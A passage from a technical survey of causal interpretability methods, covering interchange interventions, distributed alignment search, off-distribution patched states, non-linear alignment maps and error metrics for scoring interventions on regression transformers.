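A model can solve this task without computing w. After one example, it can compute the answer y₁x₂/x₁ either as (y₁/x₁) times x₂, where y₁/x₁ is w, or as (x₂/x₁) times y₁, which doesn't use w. Probing showed that the larger models often encoded w linearly, that a few seemed to encode it quadratically, and that many small ones didn't encode it at all.

Kantamneni and colleagues then ran the regression in the opposite direction, predicting the hidden state from [w, w²]. This gives a state for any value of w, and in the larger models the regression often explained much of the variation in the real states. They computed the predicted state for w = 0.5, wrote it into the model for every sequence, and divided each output by its input x to see which weight the model now appeared to use.

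The intervention worked in 4 of the 25 models, worked partly in 5, and failed in 16. Two of the partial successes were models with a quadratic encoding, whose outputs showed weights of both 0.5 and −0.5, as we would expect if the overwritten state held w² and the sign reached the output some other way.

The four successes are fairly strong evidence that the later layers needed only information about w from that site to behave as if w were 0.5. The inserted state is a function of w alone, so the input x must have reached the output by another route, for instance through the residual stream. But overwriting a whole hidden state doesn't show which part of it the network uses. The test also inserted only the state for w = 0.5, so it can't reveal whether a formula that is right at 0.5 is wrong at another value, such as −0.3.

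The sixteen failures are harder to interpret. Kantamneni and colleagues propose that such an intervention succeeds if and only if the model uses the method, which would mean that these models don't use w. I don't think the failures show this, and establishing it would require a series of exchanges.

The intervention can also fail because the fit is poor or because it deletes other information at the site. A hidden state of two numbers has little room to store w separately from other information, and adding only the computed change would have preserved the rest of the state.

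### Three ways to predict an oscillator

The physical system was the simple harmonic oscillator, such as a mass on a spring. Its position x and velocity v obey a linear equation with a 2 × 2 matrix A, which depends on the frequency and the damping. Given a series of positions and velocities at intervals of Δt, the transformer predicts the next pair. Kantamneni and colleagues considered three methods, each with its own intermediate quantity:

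- A linear multistep method combines rates of change from several earlier steps and uses AΔt.
- A Taylor expansion adds up higher-order corrections and uses powers of AΔt. They tested the third power.
- The matrix exponential e^(AΔt) turns the current position and velocity into the next ones exactly.

They again trained 25 models, first without damping, and fitted regressions to predict the hidden states from each quantity. At best, the matrix exponential explained 78 per cent of the variance, against 53 per cent for the Taylor term and 42 per cent for the multistep term. They then replaced the real hidden states with the fitted ones. With the matrix exponential, 18 of the 25 models (72 per cent) still predicted better than guessing the dataset average. With the other two methods, 44 per cent of models did, and the errors were typically about ten times larger.

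Beating the average is a weak test. This intervention also inserts the value that the run already had, so it tests whether the formula keeps the information needed for the prediction, not whether the predictions change to match a new value. In a second experiment, Kantamneni and colleagues changed Δt or the frequency, recomputed the states and checked whether the predictions fitted the altered system. The matrix exponential again did best, even in the model whose states the other two quantities explained most fully.

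Still, this comparison can't completely separate the methods. Without damping, each of the three quantities generally determines both the frequency and Δt, and therefore the other two quantities, so a flexible enough formula could compute the same hidden state from any of them. In the experiment, the states were closest to a linear function of the matrix exponential. This is good evidence for that method, but it depends on the choice of linear regression. In a related check, Kantamneni and colleagues generated artificial states from the matrix exponential alone. The other two quantities scored about as well on these as on the real states, so their apparent presence in the real states may be a by-product of the matrix exponential.

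With damping, the evidence is much weaker. The matrix exponential explained at most 16 per cent of the variance, and all three quantities together explained less than a quarter. Kantamneni and colleagues suggest that the transformer may use a method they didn't consider, that decaying motion requires less precision, or that the matrices contain more numbers to encode. They don't report an intervention score for this case.

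### Fitting the right curve

Later work improved the formulas and compared them with copying. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied how language models add two numbers a and b below 100. They fitted the hidden state at a with a helix, a combination of a straight line and circles on which a repeats every 2, 5, 10 and 100. The prompts in each pair had different values of a but the same b. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, copying the real state raised the model's score for the correct answer by 8.34. Inserting the state computed from the helix raised it by 7.21, and using a polynomial with the same number of terms raised it by 3.09.

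The effect of the copied state serves as a ceiling here, so the experimenter can measure how much the formula misses. For multiplying a by 1.5, the helix reached 5.16, compared with 7.86 for the copied state, which suggests that the helix leaves out something the model uses for that task. Kantamneni and Tegmark ran two controls for overfitting. The helix still worked on values of a left out of the fit, and a helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no effect.

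When the states lie on a curve, a straight line between two of them can pass through states that the network never produces. Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (*The Shape of Beliefs*, 2026) gave a small Llama model lists of integers drawn from a normal distribution. The model infers the distribution's mean and spread from the list. They computed the average state for a mean of 300 and for a mean of 700, then inserted the midpoint of the two, hoping for a mean of 500. The output centred on 500, but its spread was far too large. Inserting a state from a curve fitted through the averages for several means kept the spread much closer to the original.

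*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for days of the week. The model's answer moved through the days in order when the inserted values followed a fitted curve, but jumped between days that aren't neighbours when they followed a straight line. A computed residual or gradient could go wrong in the same way, and the experimenter would then reject a correct hypothesis because of a bad formula.

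### States the network never produces

Copying doesn't fully avoid this problem, because it usually replaces only part of a state. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a simple proof in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*. Suppose a network's natural states fill a disc of radius r centred at the origin, the base state is (0, r) and the source state is (r, 0). Copying the first coordinate from the source into the base gives (r, r), which is outside the disc because it is r√2 from the centre. Among convex shapes, only a box with sides parallel to the coordinate axes always contains the resulting state.

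In a regression algorithm, an interchange can create a combination of values that no prompt could produce. With the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) from the two-step example, each second-step residual and the matching entry of w(1) are both half the target, so they are always equal. Exchanging the residuals put −1.5 and 2 next to w(1) = (1, 0.5), which breaks this equality. The hand-built linear-attention network still works because its layers apply the same formula to any numbers. Training exposes a network with non-linear parts only to combinations that occur, so it may not handle this one correctly.

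Grant and colleagues measured how common such divergence is in three kinds of intervention on language models: adding the average difference between two conditions, replacing a state with its reconstruction by a sparse autoencoder (a network that rebuilds each state from a few active features), and exchanging values within a learned subspace. They used the earth mover's distance, which is roughly the average distance that points in one cloud must move to turn it into another. In all three cases, the altered states were further from the natural ones than natural states were from each other.

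Some divergence is harmless. If the next layer multiplies the state by a matrix W, a change v with Wv = 0 has no effect on the result. A later layer may also use only the sign of a coordinate, so its exact size doesn't matter. This second case is less likely in regression, because the output is a number that usually depends on the coordinate's size.

Their example of harmful divergence uses a network with three hidden units, each of which outputs zero unless its input is positive. The network assigns an input to class A when the units add up to more than zero:

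u1 = max(0, 0.75h1 + 0.25h2 + 0.5h4 − 0.5)

u2 = max(0, h2 − 0.5)

u3 = max(0, h1 + h2 − h3 − h4)

Class A has the natural states (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), with totals of 0.25 and 0.5. Class B has (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), both with a total of zero. The third unit is silent for all four. Adding the average difference between the classes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to the first class B state gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The total is now 0.5, so the network answers A, as the experimenter hoped. But the whole total comes from the third unit, which the network never uses on natural states. (A later section deals with such dormant pathways.)

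Moving the altered state to the nearest mixture of class A states gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), and the network no longer answers A. This shows that the earlier success was false, but the new state is the average of the two class A states, and an average of natural states may not be natural itself.

To reduce divergence, Grant and colleagues add a penalty while learning which subspace to exchange. For each exchange, they average natural states that have the variable values the altered state should have. The penalty grows with the distance and the angle between the altered state and this average. On a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small weight on the penalty brought the altered states closer to the natural ones without lowering IIA.

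Grant and colleagues also tried a version of the penalty that applies only to the subspaces carrying the variables, on a small network that sorted artificial states into ten classes. Compared with training on outputs alone, training on this penalty alone cut the earth mover's distance along those dimensions from 0.032 to 0.007, while IIA rose from 0.997 to 0.9988. The subspaces also transferred better to classes outside the training set. Across 30 training runs, the distance explained 73 per cent of the variance in IIA on such classes. However, they point out that a smaller distance doesn't rule out hidden pathways.

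The penalty is harder to apply to real-valued variables. The language-model task had continuous values, and its dataset contained few natural states with the right combination, so Grant and colleagues generated a new prompt for every exchange. In regression, a suitable prompt doesn't always exist. For example, no prompt with the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) has both w(1) = (1, 0.5) and residuals of −1.5 and 2, so there are no natural states to average.

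### Measuring the distance

Experimenters can at least measure how far their altered states are from unaltered ones. They record the site's states on a few thousand unaltered prompts and find the distance from each altered state to its nearest recorded neighbour. To learn what distances are normal, they do the same for unaltered states from new prompts. If most altered states are further from their nearest neighbour than 95 per cent of the new unaltered states are, the intervention has moved the states outside their usual range.

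*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* offers a worked example with different measures.

This 2026 paper compares the direction and length of altered states in Gemma 3, a Google language model, with the natural variation over 3,000 trials. The altered states were 0.91 to 1.10 times their original length, and the middle 90 per cent of natural pairs had length ratios between 0.90 and 1.11. In a control, the same interventions one token later moved the states about as far but had a very different effect on the model's stated confidence, so general disruption can't explain the result.

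The cut-off has to come from natural states at the same site, because a fixed threshold is less reliable. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library, uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures distance along each direction in units of its natural spread, and by default flags anything above 2. For normally distributed states with 32 dimensions, the typical distance is about 5.7, so this threshold would flag nearly every natural state.

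The experimenter should also measure the states of all the tokens together, and repeat the measurement in later layers, because a check on one token at a time can miss an impossible combination. In the one above, each example token looks normal by itself, since some prompt does give the input (1, 0) a residual of −1.5. Only the prediction at the query token doesn't fit. Whole-state patching at one token also needs this joint check, because the copied state is natural by itself but the states around it come from another run.

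A short distance to the nearest natural state doesn't show that the network used its normal mechanism. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted extra pathways in four language models that were inactive on every test prompt, so they knew which interventions succeeded only because of a planted pathway. They then tested whether distance could identify these false successes. On a task of choosing between "he" and "she", distance scored between 0.21 and 0.46, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The false successes were, if anything, closer to natural states than the genuine ones. Liu and Chen suggest that a small change can be enough to change the answer through a planted pathway, while a genuine success often needs a larger change.

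Their alternative is to rerun the altered network while holding each unit after the site within the range it has in natural runs with the same answer, and measure how much of the effect disappears. The score was 0.82 or higher when the planted pathway pushed individual units out of their normal range. When every unit stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual, the score in the three larger models fell to between 0.39 and 0.70. In regression, hardly any two runs have the same output, so the experimenter would have to take the normal ranges from runs with similar outputs and decide how similar they must be.

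## Learning which subspace carries the variable

Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns which subspace to exchange. Geiger and colleagues introduced it in the same paper as the rotated AND network.

### DAS step by step

1. Freeze the network, so that its weights can't change, and write down the high-level model.
2. Choose a site and a number of coordinates k. Start with a random orthogonal matrix R. Multiplying a state h by R describes the same state in rotated coordinates.
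3. Draw a base and a source prompt, and compute the counterfactual output with the high-level model.
4. Run the network on both prompts up to the site. Replace the first k coordinates of Rh_b with those of Rh_s, rotate back with Rᵀ, and let the base run continue.
5. Measure how far the altered output is from the counterfactual output. Backpropagation through the frozen later layers shows how to change R to reduce this loss.
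6. Update R, keeping it orthogonal, and repeat with new pairs until the loss stops falling. Then test R on pairs that played no part in the search.

The first k rows of R are the columns of P in the exchange formula h_b + P Pᵀ(h_s − h_b). The other rows don't affect the exchange, so *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, trains only the first k. For a state of 4,096 numbers, a full rotation has 16.8 million entries, while ten rows have 40,960. To align several variables at once, the experimenter gives each variable its own block of coordinates, and each block can have its own source.

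### From cross-entropy to squared error

The experiments of Geiger and colleagues had outputs such as "true" and "false", and they minimised the cross-entropy. When there is one right answer, this is minus the logarithm of the probability that the altered network assigns to it. A regression network outputs a number and no probabilities. Their definition of DAS allows any differentiable loss, however, so squared error can take its place:

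L(R) = (1/|D|) Σ (altered output − counterfactual output)²,

where the sum runs over the pairs of base and source in D. The two losses are closely related. If we treat the network's output as the mean of a normal distribution with a fixed spread, the cross-entropy equals the squared error up to a constant factor and an added constant. In practice they behave differently, because cross-entropy keeps rewarding a larger push towards the right answer, whereas squared error also penalises overshooting. (The choice also influences how large an effect the learned subspace has compared with whole-state patching.)

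The AND network illustrates the search. If we allow real-valued inputs and remove the threshold, the output is h1 + h2 = 1.28 x1 + 0.60 x2. The hypothesis is that one direction carries x1. Suppose the differences between source and base in x1 and x2 are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. If we exchange a direction at an angle θ to the correct one, (0.94, 0.34), the loss is 2 sin²θ. The second hidden unit's direction is 70 degrees off, which gives a loss of 1.77. Starting there with a step size of 0.25, gradient descent reduces the angle to 52 degrees, then 24, then 2.6, and then practically zero on the fourth step.

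The slope is zero at exactly 90 degrees, so the search wouldn't move from there. Real networks have many more places where a search can get stuck, so Geiger and colleagues ran each search from three random starts and reported the best result. In the formula, a pair whose inputs differ by twice as much contributes four times the loss at a given angle, so the pairs with large differences mostly determine which subspace DAS finds.

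### How many coordinates a vector needs

A general d-dimensional gradient needs at least d linear coordinates. Suppose the state stores the gradient g as Bg plus other information. The exchange takes only the k numbers Pᵀh_s from the source. If k is smaller than d, there is a non-zero vector v with PᵀBv = 0. Two sources whose gradients differ by v but whose states are otherwise the same then produce the same altered state, although the hypothesis predicts different outputs for most queries.

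If the last step's gradients and the queries have no preferred direction, exchanging the best k coordinates leaves (d − k)/d of the squared error found without any exchange. For a ten-dimensional gradient, exchanging nine coordinates still leaves a tenth of that error. The loss on new pairs should therefore fall linearly with k and become flat at k = d.

If the loss reaches its minimum much earlier, the prompts may not vary enough. In the two-step example, both runs had the query (1, 2), and exchanging the whole second-step gradient gave 1.75. Exchanging only its component along (1, 2) also gives 1.75, because the second-step gradient affects the output only through its dot product with the query. If both queries are instead (1, 0), the predicted output for exchanging the whole gradient is 0.25, but exchanging only the component along (1, 2) gives 1.25. An experimenter who never varies the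 query could therefore wrongly conclude that a single coordinate holds the entire gradient.

A subspace can also be too large. Geiger and colleagues trained a network to decide whether two pairs of objects are alike in being equal or unequal. With one coordinate for each of the two equality variables, IIA in the first layer was 0.88. With two it was 0.97, and with eight it was 1.00, but by then the two variables took up the whole 16-unit layer. (The best score from searching over groups of units was 0.60.)

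In a second experiment, they fine-tuned the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence implies another. A subspace of 256 coordinates appeared to carry a true-or-false variable for whether one word entails another, with an IIA of 100 per cent. They then learned a second rotation inside that subspace and found that it split almost perfectly into parts representing the identities of the two words. The subspace therefore stored the word identities, and later layers could compute the entailment relation from them. The same test on the equality network gave chance results, so that network had computed the equality itself.

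Residuals have a similar problem. A site might store the target y_i and the prediction w·x_i in separate directions, with later layers using only their difference. Exchanging either both directions or just the single direction of their difference would transfer the residual, so a small k can't show that the subtraction has already happened. If the experimenter can use the second rotation to exchange the target while leaving the prediction alone, the site still holds both.

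### Variables spread over several tokens

Residuals are spread over the example tokens, so one can learn a single direction and exchange it at all of those tokens at once. *Model Alignment Search* (Grant, 2025), which exchanges states between different networks, uses the same rotation at every token from the first up to a chosen position. This approach has few parameters and works for prompts of any length, but it assumes that the network encodes the variable the same way at every position.

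The experimenter can also join the states of all the tokens into one long vector and search for a subspace of the joined space. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) did this with GPT-2 small on sums of three numbers. The prompts had six tokens with 768 dimensions each, and subspaces of 64, 128 and 256 dimensions gave similar results. For 41 tokens with 256 dimensions each, a full rotation would have 110 million entries, so it makes sense to learn only the k vectors that span the subspace. A direction in the joined space still has 41 times as many free parameters as a direction shared by all the tokens, and it needs correspondingly more training pairs to avoid overfitting.

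In the hand-built network, no token stores the gradient, so neither option finds it. The experimenter can instead flatten the value-key matrix into one vector and apply DAS to it.

### Learning the size of the subspace

Ordinary DAS requires a separate search for each k. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, replaced this with Boundless DAS, which learns the size along with the rotation. Each rotated coordinate i gets a weight m_i between 0 and 1, and its new value is (1 − m_i) times the base value plus m_i times the source value. For a variable that occupies the first coordinates, the weight is essentially

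m_i = sigmoid((b − i)/β).

The sigmoid function rises smoothly from 0 to 1, b is the learned boundary, and the temperature β controls how sharp the boundary is. With b = 3.5 and β = 1, the first five weights are 0.92, 0.82, 0.62, 0.38 and 0.18. Every coordinate near the boundary influences the loss, so gradient descent can move b. Lowering β to 0.1 makes the third weight 0.99 and the fourth 0.01. The method lowers β during training and rounds the weights to 0 or 1 before testing. Rounding matters for real-valued variables because a weight of 0.5 moves a coordinate only halfway to the source's value.

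When Wu and colleagues applied the method to a language model with 4,096-dimensional states, each successfully aligned variable took up 5 to 10 per cent of the space, or roughly 200 to 400 coordinates. The variables were true-or-false and in principle needed only one coordinate, so the learned size isn't an estimate of the variable's dimension. In regression, the hypothesis already specifies d, and a search with k fixed at d tests it more directly than one that also learns k.

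### Prices in Alpaca

Wu and colleagues studied Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters that follows instructions. The prompt told it to say yes only if an amount was between two prices, such as 3.50 and 8.50 dollars. Alpaca was right 85 per cent of the time. They compared four high-level models that all solve the task perfectly:

| Hypothesis | Variable exchanged | Best IIA | IIA with a random rotation |
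|---|---|---|---|
| Left boundary | Whether the amount is above the lower price | 0.90 | about 0.50 |
| Both boundaries | That check and the one for the upper price | 0.86 | about 0.50 |
| Midpoint distance | The midpoint of the range | 0.70 | about 0.60 |
| Bracket identity | The pair of prices | 0.72 | about 0.60 |

The third model compares the amount's distance from the midpoint with half the width of the range. For an amount of 8.00 and a range from 3.50 to 8.50, the distance is 2.00 and half the width is 2.50, so the answer is yes. If the intervention replaces the midpoint with a source midpoint of 4.00, the distance rises to 4.00 and the answer becomes no.

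The boundary checks clearly did better, even allowing for the different baselines, and they also transferred well. Wu and colleagues learned a rotation with the range 5.49 to 8.49 and tested it on 2.51 to 5.51, and the IIA stayed at about 0.95. It was 0.83 both when they added irrelevant text before the instruction and when they changed the answers to "True" and "False".

The comparison is less conclusive about the midpoint, the real-valued variable. Apart from one control position, the search covered only tokens from the amount onwards. Alpaca can't check a boundary until it has read the amount, but it could compute a midpoint as soon as it has read the two prices and store it at a token before the amount. The low score is therefore evidence only against a midpoint in a linear subspace at the tested sites. The output is also only yes or no. In the example above, every midpoint between 5.50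 and 10.50 gives the answer yes, so the test could hardly show how precisely a subspace carries the midpoint.

### Numbers in counting networks

*Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (Grant, Goodman and McClelland, 2025) studied a variable whose size matters more directly. The networks received between 1 and 20 object tokens, then a trigger token, and had to produce one response token per object token, followed by an end token. The main experiments used GRUs and LSTMs, recurrent networks that read one token at a time and carry a single state forward.

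In one hypothesised program, a Count variable goes up with each object and down with each response, and a Phase variable records whether the trigger has appeared. Another program keeps separate counts of objects and responses and stops when they are equal. If there have been 5 objects in the base run and 12 in the source run, replacing the base run's Count with the source run's should make the network continue as if there had been 12. A trial counted as correct only if the network got every remaining token right.

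When the objects and responses used different tokens, DAS with a rotation aligned the networks better with the up-and-down program than with the two-count program. Copying individual units was not enough. In one LSTM, copying two units whose activity closely followed the count gave an IIA of only 0.399.

IIA fell gradually as the counts got larger and as the difference between the two counts grew. If the network stored each number as a separate symbol, there would be no obvious reason for an exchange of 3 for 15 to fail more often than an exchange of 3 for 4. Grant and colleagues therefore call the variables graded, or symbol-like. A small proportional error would produce this pattern. If an exchange moves the count by 97 per cent of the difference, a difference of 2 leaves an error of 0.06, which disappears when the network produces a whole number of responses, while a difference of 18 leaves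 an error of 0.54, which is enough to add or drop a response.

The pattern might also arise because large counts were rarer, both in the networks' training, since every sequence that reaches 15 also passes through 3, and among the pairs used for DAS. Grant and colleagues mention both imbalances but didn't test whether the pattern remains without them. In regression, the experimenter can sample the values evenly and measure the proportional error directly.

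Two-layer transformers solved the same task differently. When Grant and colleagues replaced the entire state of the latest token after the first layer, the network's later behaviour was unchanged 96.4 per cent of the time, so no subspace of that state could have carried a running count. They prove that a transformer needs a new attention layer for each update to a running total, so a shallow one has to recompute the count from the earlier tokens. The gradient descent construction uses one layer per step for the same reason.

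### Rotations and general linear maps

A rotation can separate two variables only if the network stores them in perpendicular directions. Suppose the state is u·(1, 0) + v·(0.6, 0.8). The direction (0.8, −0.6) is perpendicular to the one that stores v, so the value along it depends only on u. But exchanging that value also changes the state along (0.8, −0.6), so if the source's u is larger by 1, the exchange raises u by 1, as intended, and lowers v by 0.6. A general invertible matrix avoids this because it can read u along (0.8, −0.6) and write it along (1, 0).

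This freedom makes the test less specific. In a version of the counting task where objects and responses shared one token, rotations gave low scores for both programs in the GRUs, while general linear maps gave more than 95 per cent for both. Grant and colleagues point out that Count is the difference between the two separate counts, so a linear map can turn one description into the other. But a further program reached only 72.2 per cent in the GRUs trained on different tokens and 89.4 per cent in those trained on shared tokens.

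Gradient descent has the same ambiguity, because a general linear map can turn a state that holds the old and new weights into one that holds the old weights and the update. Allowing only rotations is stricter, but a correct hypothesis can then fail the test just because two variables are not stored at right angles.

### What unrestricted maps can do

Geiger and colleagues noted that DAS would also work with non-linear maps, provided they are invertible and differentiable. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without any restriction beyond invertibility, the test becomes empty. Any network can be aligned perfectly with any algorithm for the same task, under five assumptions:

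- The set of possible inputs is countable, meaning that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on.
- No two inputs produce the same state in any layer.
- From every layer, some state leads to each possible output, with no ties.
- The network has enough layers and units to give each variable a coordinate in the right order, with at least one coordinate left over in every layer.
- The network solves the task.

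The proof builds the map as a kind of lookup table. It first chooses coordinates so that each one alone identifies the input, which is possible because there are more real numbers than inputs. The value of a variable can then be looked up from whichever coordinate represents it. An interchange intervention combines, say, one coordinate from prompt 17 with the others from prompt 42. No ordinary run produces that combination, so the map can send it to any unused state. The proof picks a state from which the network gives the counterfactual output. Such a state is always available because uncountably many states lead to each possible output.

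The intervention then succeeds on every pair, but the map contains the algorithm, and the network only has to produce the answer the intervention steers it to. As Zaghw and colleagues also note, agreement under interventions doesn't by itself show where a network represents each variable.

Sutter and colleagues showed that gradient descent can find such maps in practice. They tested Pythia language models on indirect object identification, the task of completing a text like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with the right name. The hypothesised variable was whether the two names appear in the same order in the completed second sentence as in the first. With a reversible neural network as the alignment map, IIA reached 100 per cent in randomly initialised models of every size tested, from 31 to 410 million parameters. The largest model begins to learn the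 task only around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map scored almost perfectly at every step. Linear maps came close to a perfect score only in the fully trained model.

The theorem doesn't cover these results, because an untrained model doesn't solve the task. The results also rely on pairs whose base and source prompts differ, because when the two are the same, no map can raise the IIA above the model's ordinary accuracy.

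Earlier control experiments had raised milder concerns. Geiger and colleagues applied DAS to random networks on the equality task. IIA stayed at chance for small networks but rose when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-dimensional input. Wu and colleagues ran Boundless DAS on a randomly initialised version of Alpaca's architecture and found an alignment with IIA of up to 69 per cent, close to the 66 per cent achieved by always giving the most common answer. Its IIA fell to zero on all their transfer tests and on a second random network.

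### Should the map be linear?

Sutter and colleagues conclude that causal abstraction is not enough without an assumption about how networks encode information. They recommend deciding case by case which maps to allow. An experimenter with reason to expect a linear encoding can restrict the map to linear functions. Anyone else has to weigh the map's accuracy against its complexity, and they know of no principled rule for doing so.

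There are good reasons to prefer linear maps. In the Pythia experiments, their IIA roughly followed the model's ability to do the task, as it should in a useful test. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) uses only linear maps because success with a non-linear map shows less, and because the size of a linear edit is easy to compare with the changes that ordinary exchanges produce. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that nobody had yet found a causal variable with a non-linear encoding in a pretrained large language model. Linearity also makes the number of coordinates meaningful, because a non-linear map can store a whole vector in one number, for instance by interleaving digits so that 0.12 and 0.34 become 0.1324.

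Attention computes its keys, queries and values as linear functions of the state (after a rescaling, in most architectures). In a transformer that does regression, a residual that an attention layer uses as a value should therefore be linearly available to that layer. This argument doesn't extend to variables that a non-linear block reads first.

Some networks use non-linear encodings. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* cites small recurrent networks that repeat sequences of symbols and store them in layers, like an onion. A linear search would reject a true hypothesis about these networks. *Non-linear Interventions on Large Language Models* (2026) therefore trains invertible non-linear maps on interchange interventions. However, restricting the search to linear maps does not guarantee that the subspace it finds is one the network uses. Sutter and colleagues found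 that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy, which suggests that linear maps, like non-linear ones, can learn part of the task. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that even rotations can fit spurious subspaces.

Sutter and colleagues give the most useful reply to their own theorem, which is that a perfect map may not generalise. Under the theorem, a perfect map exists for a known set of inputs, but it may not be learnable from a sample or work on new inputs. Their maps worked on new sentences with familiar names, but IIA was low when the training and test names differed. A map that had found a real variable for word order should have worked with new names too.

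### Real-valued outputs

The theorem doesn't carry over directly to regression, although one step of its proof can be adapted. That step relies on each output class having a whole region of states that lead to it, since a small change in the state doesn't change the most likely answer. An exact number such as 12 has no such region. But if some states give outputs above 12 and others below it, every continuous path between them passes through a state that gives exactly 12. In two or more dimensions there are uncountably many separate paths, so there are uncountably many such states. The step therefore still works if the network can reach outputs on both sides of every counterfactual value.

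The assumption of countable inputs is a bigger problem, because prompts with real-valued entries are not countable. The proof no longer guarantees that there are unused states, since ordinary runs might occupy all of them. Its map also can't be continuous if the prompts vary in more than one dimension, because no continuous function gives every point of a plane its own real number. The reversible networks that people train are continuous, so they can't implement this construction over the whole range of prompts.

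Although the theorem strictly doesn't apply to real-valued inputs, a flexible enough map can still memorise the prompts in any experiment, because they form a finite and therefore countable list. Sutter and colleagues' equality task had real-valued inputs, and their most complex maps still reached more than 80 per cent IIA on random networks.

The assumption that the network solves the task also fails, because a trained regression network nearly always has some error. No map can remove that error when base and source are the same prompt, but a flexible map can correct it on other pairs. If the network matches the algorithm much more closely with the intervention than without it, that suggests the map is doing some of the computation.

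For a regression transformer, the random-network control means repeating the whole search on an untrained copy, with the same site, k and number of pairs. The experimenter should then compare both learned maps on prompts from outside the range used in training, such as larger weight vectors or inputs with a different spread. The trained network must still predict accurately on these prompts, because otherwise a poor result for its map isn't evidence about the subspace.

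## Scoring the match by output error

Exact agreement is too strict a test in regression, so the experimenter has to measure how far each altered output is from the counterfactual output. There are several ways to measure this error, and the same experiment can score very well on one and very poorly on another.

For each pair, let b be the output of the unaltered base run, p the output of the altered (patched) run, and c the counterfactual output from the high-level model. The usual scores are:

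- the share within a tolerance: the fraction of pairs with |p − c| ≤ ε
- the mean squared error: the average of (p − c)², which is also the loss that distributed alignment search minimises in regression
- R-squared: 1 − (average of (p − c)²) / (variance of c)
- the normalised score: 1 − (average of (p − c)²) / (average of (b − c)²)

The first two measures depend on the scale of the outputs. R-squared removes the scale by comparing the altered network with a baseline that always predicts the average counterfactual output. The normalised score instead compares it with the unaltered network. This score is 1 for a perfect match, 0 if the intervention leaves the error unchanged, and negative if it increases the error.

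### An exchange with no effect

Suppose the counterfactual outputs have a variance of 4, and the unaltered outputs differ from them with a mean squared error of 0.25. An intervention with no effect leaves p equal to b, so its mean squared error is also 0.25. Its R-squared is 1 − 0.25/4 = 0.94, which most readers would take as strong support for the hypothesis, but its normalised score is 1 − 0.25/0.25 = 0.

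R-squared is high here because the counterfactual outputs vary mostly for reasons unrelated to the exchange, such as different queries in the base prompts. This can easily happen with a late gradient step. By then the prediction has almost settled, so exchanging the gradient should change it only slightly, while predictions differ widely between prompts.

The table gives all four scores for several interventions in this example, assuming the outputs and the gaps b − c are normally distributed.

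| Effect on the output | Mean squared error | R-squared | Normalised score | Share within 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.94 | 0 | 31% |
| Moves it halfway to c | 0.06 | 0.98 | 0.75 | 58% |
| Moves it 90 per cent of the way | 0.0025 | 0.999 | 0.99 | 100% |
| Moves it twice as far as predicted | 0.25 | 0.94 | 0 | 31% |
| Moves it the right distance in the wrong direction | 1.00 | 0.75 | −3 | 16% |
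| Replaces it with the average c | 4.00 | 0 | −15 | 8% |

Even an intervention that always moves the output in the wrong direction has an R-squared of 0.75. The tolerance score has the same weakness if ε is large. With ε = 1, leaving the output unchanged counts as a success on 95 per cent of pairs.

How lenient R-squared is depends on the correlation between b and c. If they have the same mean and variance and a correlation of ρ, the unaltered network has an R-squared of 2ρ − 1, which is 0.94 when ρ is 0.97 but −1 when b and c are uncorrelated. An experimenter who prefers R-squared or a tolerance should therefore also report the unaltered network's score.

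The normalised score squares the errors, so an exchange that moves every output halfway scores 0.75. Taking the square root of each average before dividing gives 0.5, which is easier to interpret.

A site can also score highly without carrying the hypothesised variable. In the earlier example with two gradient steps, exchanging the second-step gradient should change the output from 3.0 to 1.75. If the site carried only the source's final answer, the output would instead change to 1.25. The squared error against 1.75 would still fall from 1.56 to 0.25, giving a normalised score of 0.84. The experimenter should therefore score the same altered outputs against rival hypotheses. Plain mean squared error is better for this comparison, because each hypothesis has its own counterfactual outputs and so its own denominator in the normalised score.

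The order of averaging and dividing also matters. Suppose an exchange reduces the squared error from 4 to 0.04 on one pair and raises it from 0.0001 to 0.01 on another. The scores for the two pairs are 0.99 and −99, so their average is about −49, even though both final errors are small. Averaging the errors before dividing gives a score of 0.99. *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026), a paper on merged language models, also averages before dividing when it measures an intervention's effect. It keeps the denominator from the unpatched model fixed, so that only the intervention can change the result, and calculates confidence intervals by resampling prompts. Resampling prompts makes sense for interchange interventions too, because one prompt usually appears in many pairs, and treating those pairs as independent would make the intervals too narrow.

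### The network's own error as a noise floor

A trained network doesn't match the high-level model exactly, even without an intervention. If its mean squared error against the model is 0.01 on unaltered prompts, we can't expect an altered run to do much better. In the example above, where not intervening gives an error of 0.25, the highest normalised score we can expect is about 1 − 0.01/0.25 = 0.96. If not intervening gave an error of 0.02, the highest expected score would be about 0.5, and the experimenter would need pairs with larger predicted changes.

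This floor is the distance between the network's output and the hypothesised algorithm's output, which can differ greatly from the network's distance to the right answer. For the base prompt of the two-step example, gradient descent gives 3.0 and least squares gives 4. A network that outputs 3.02 therefore matches two steps of gradient descent very closely, even though it predicts poorly. If a network's outputs are far from the high-level model's on ordinary prompts, the hypothesis has already failed and no intervention is needed.

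The floor is also a sensible basis for setting the tolerance ε. One could choose ε so that 95 per cent of unaltered runs fall within it, then check whether about the same share of altered runs do.

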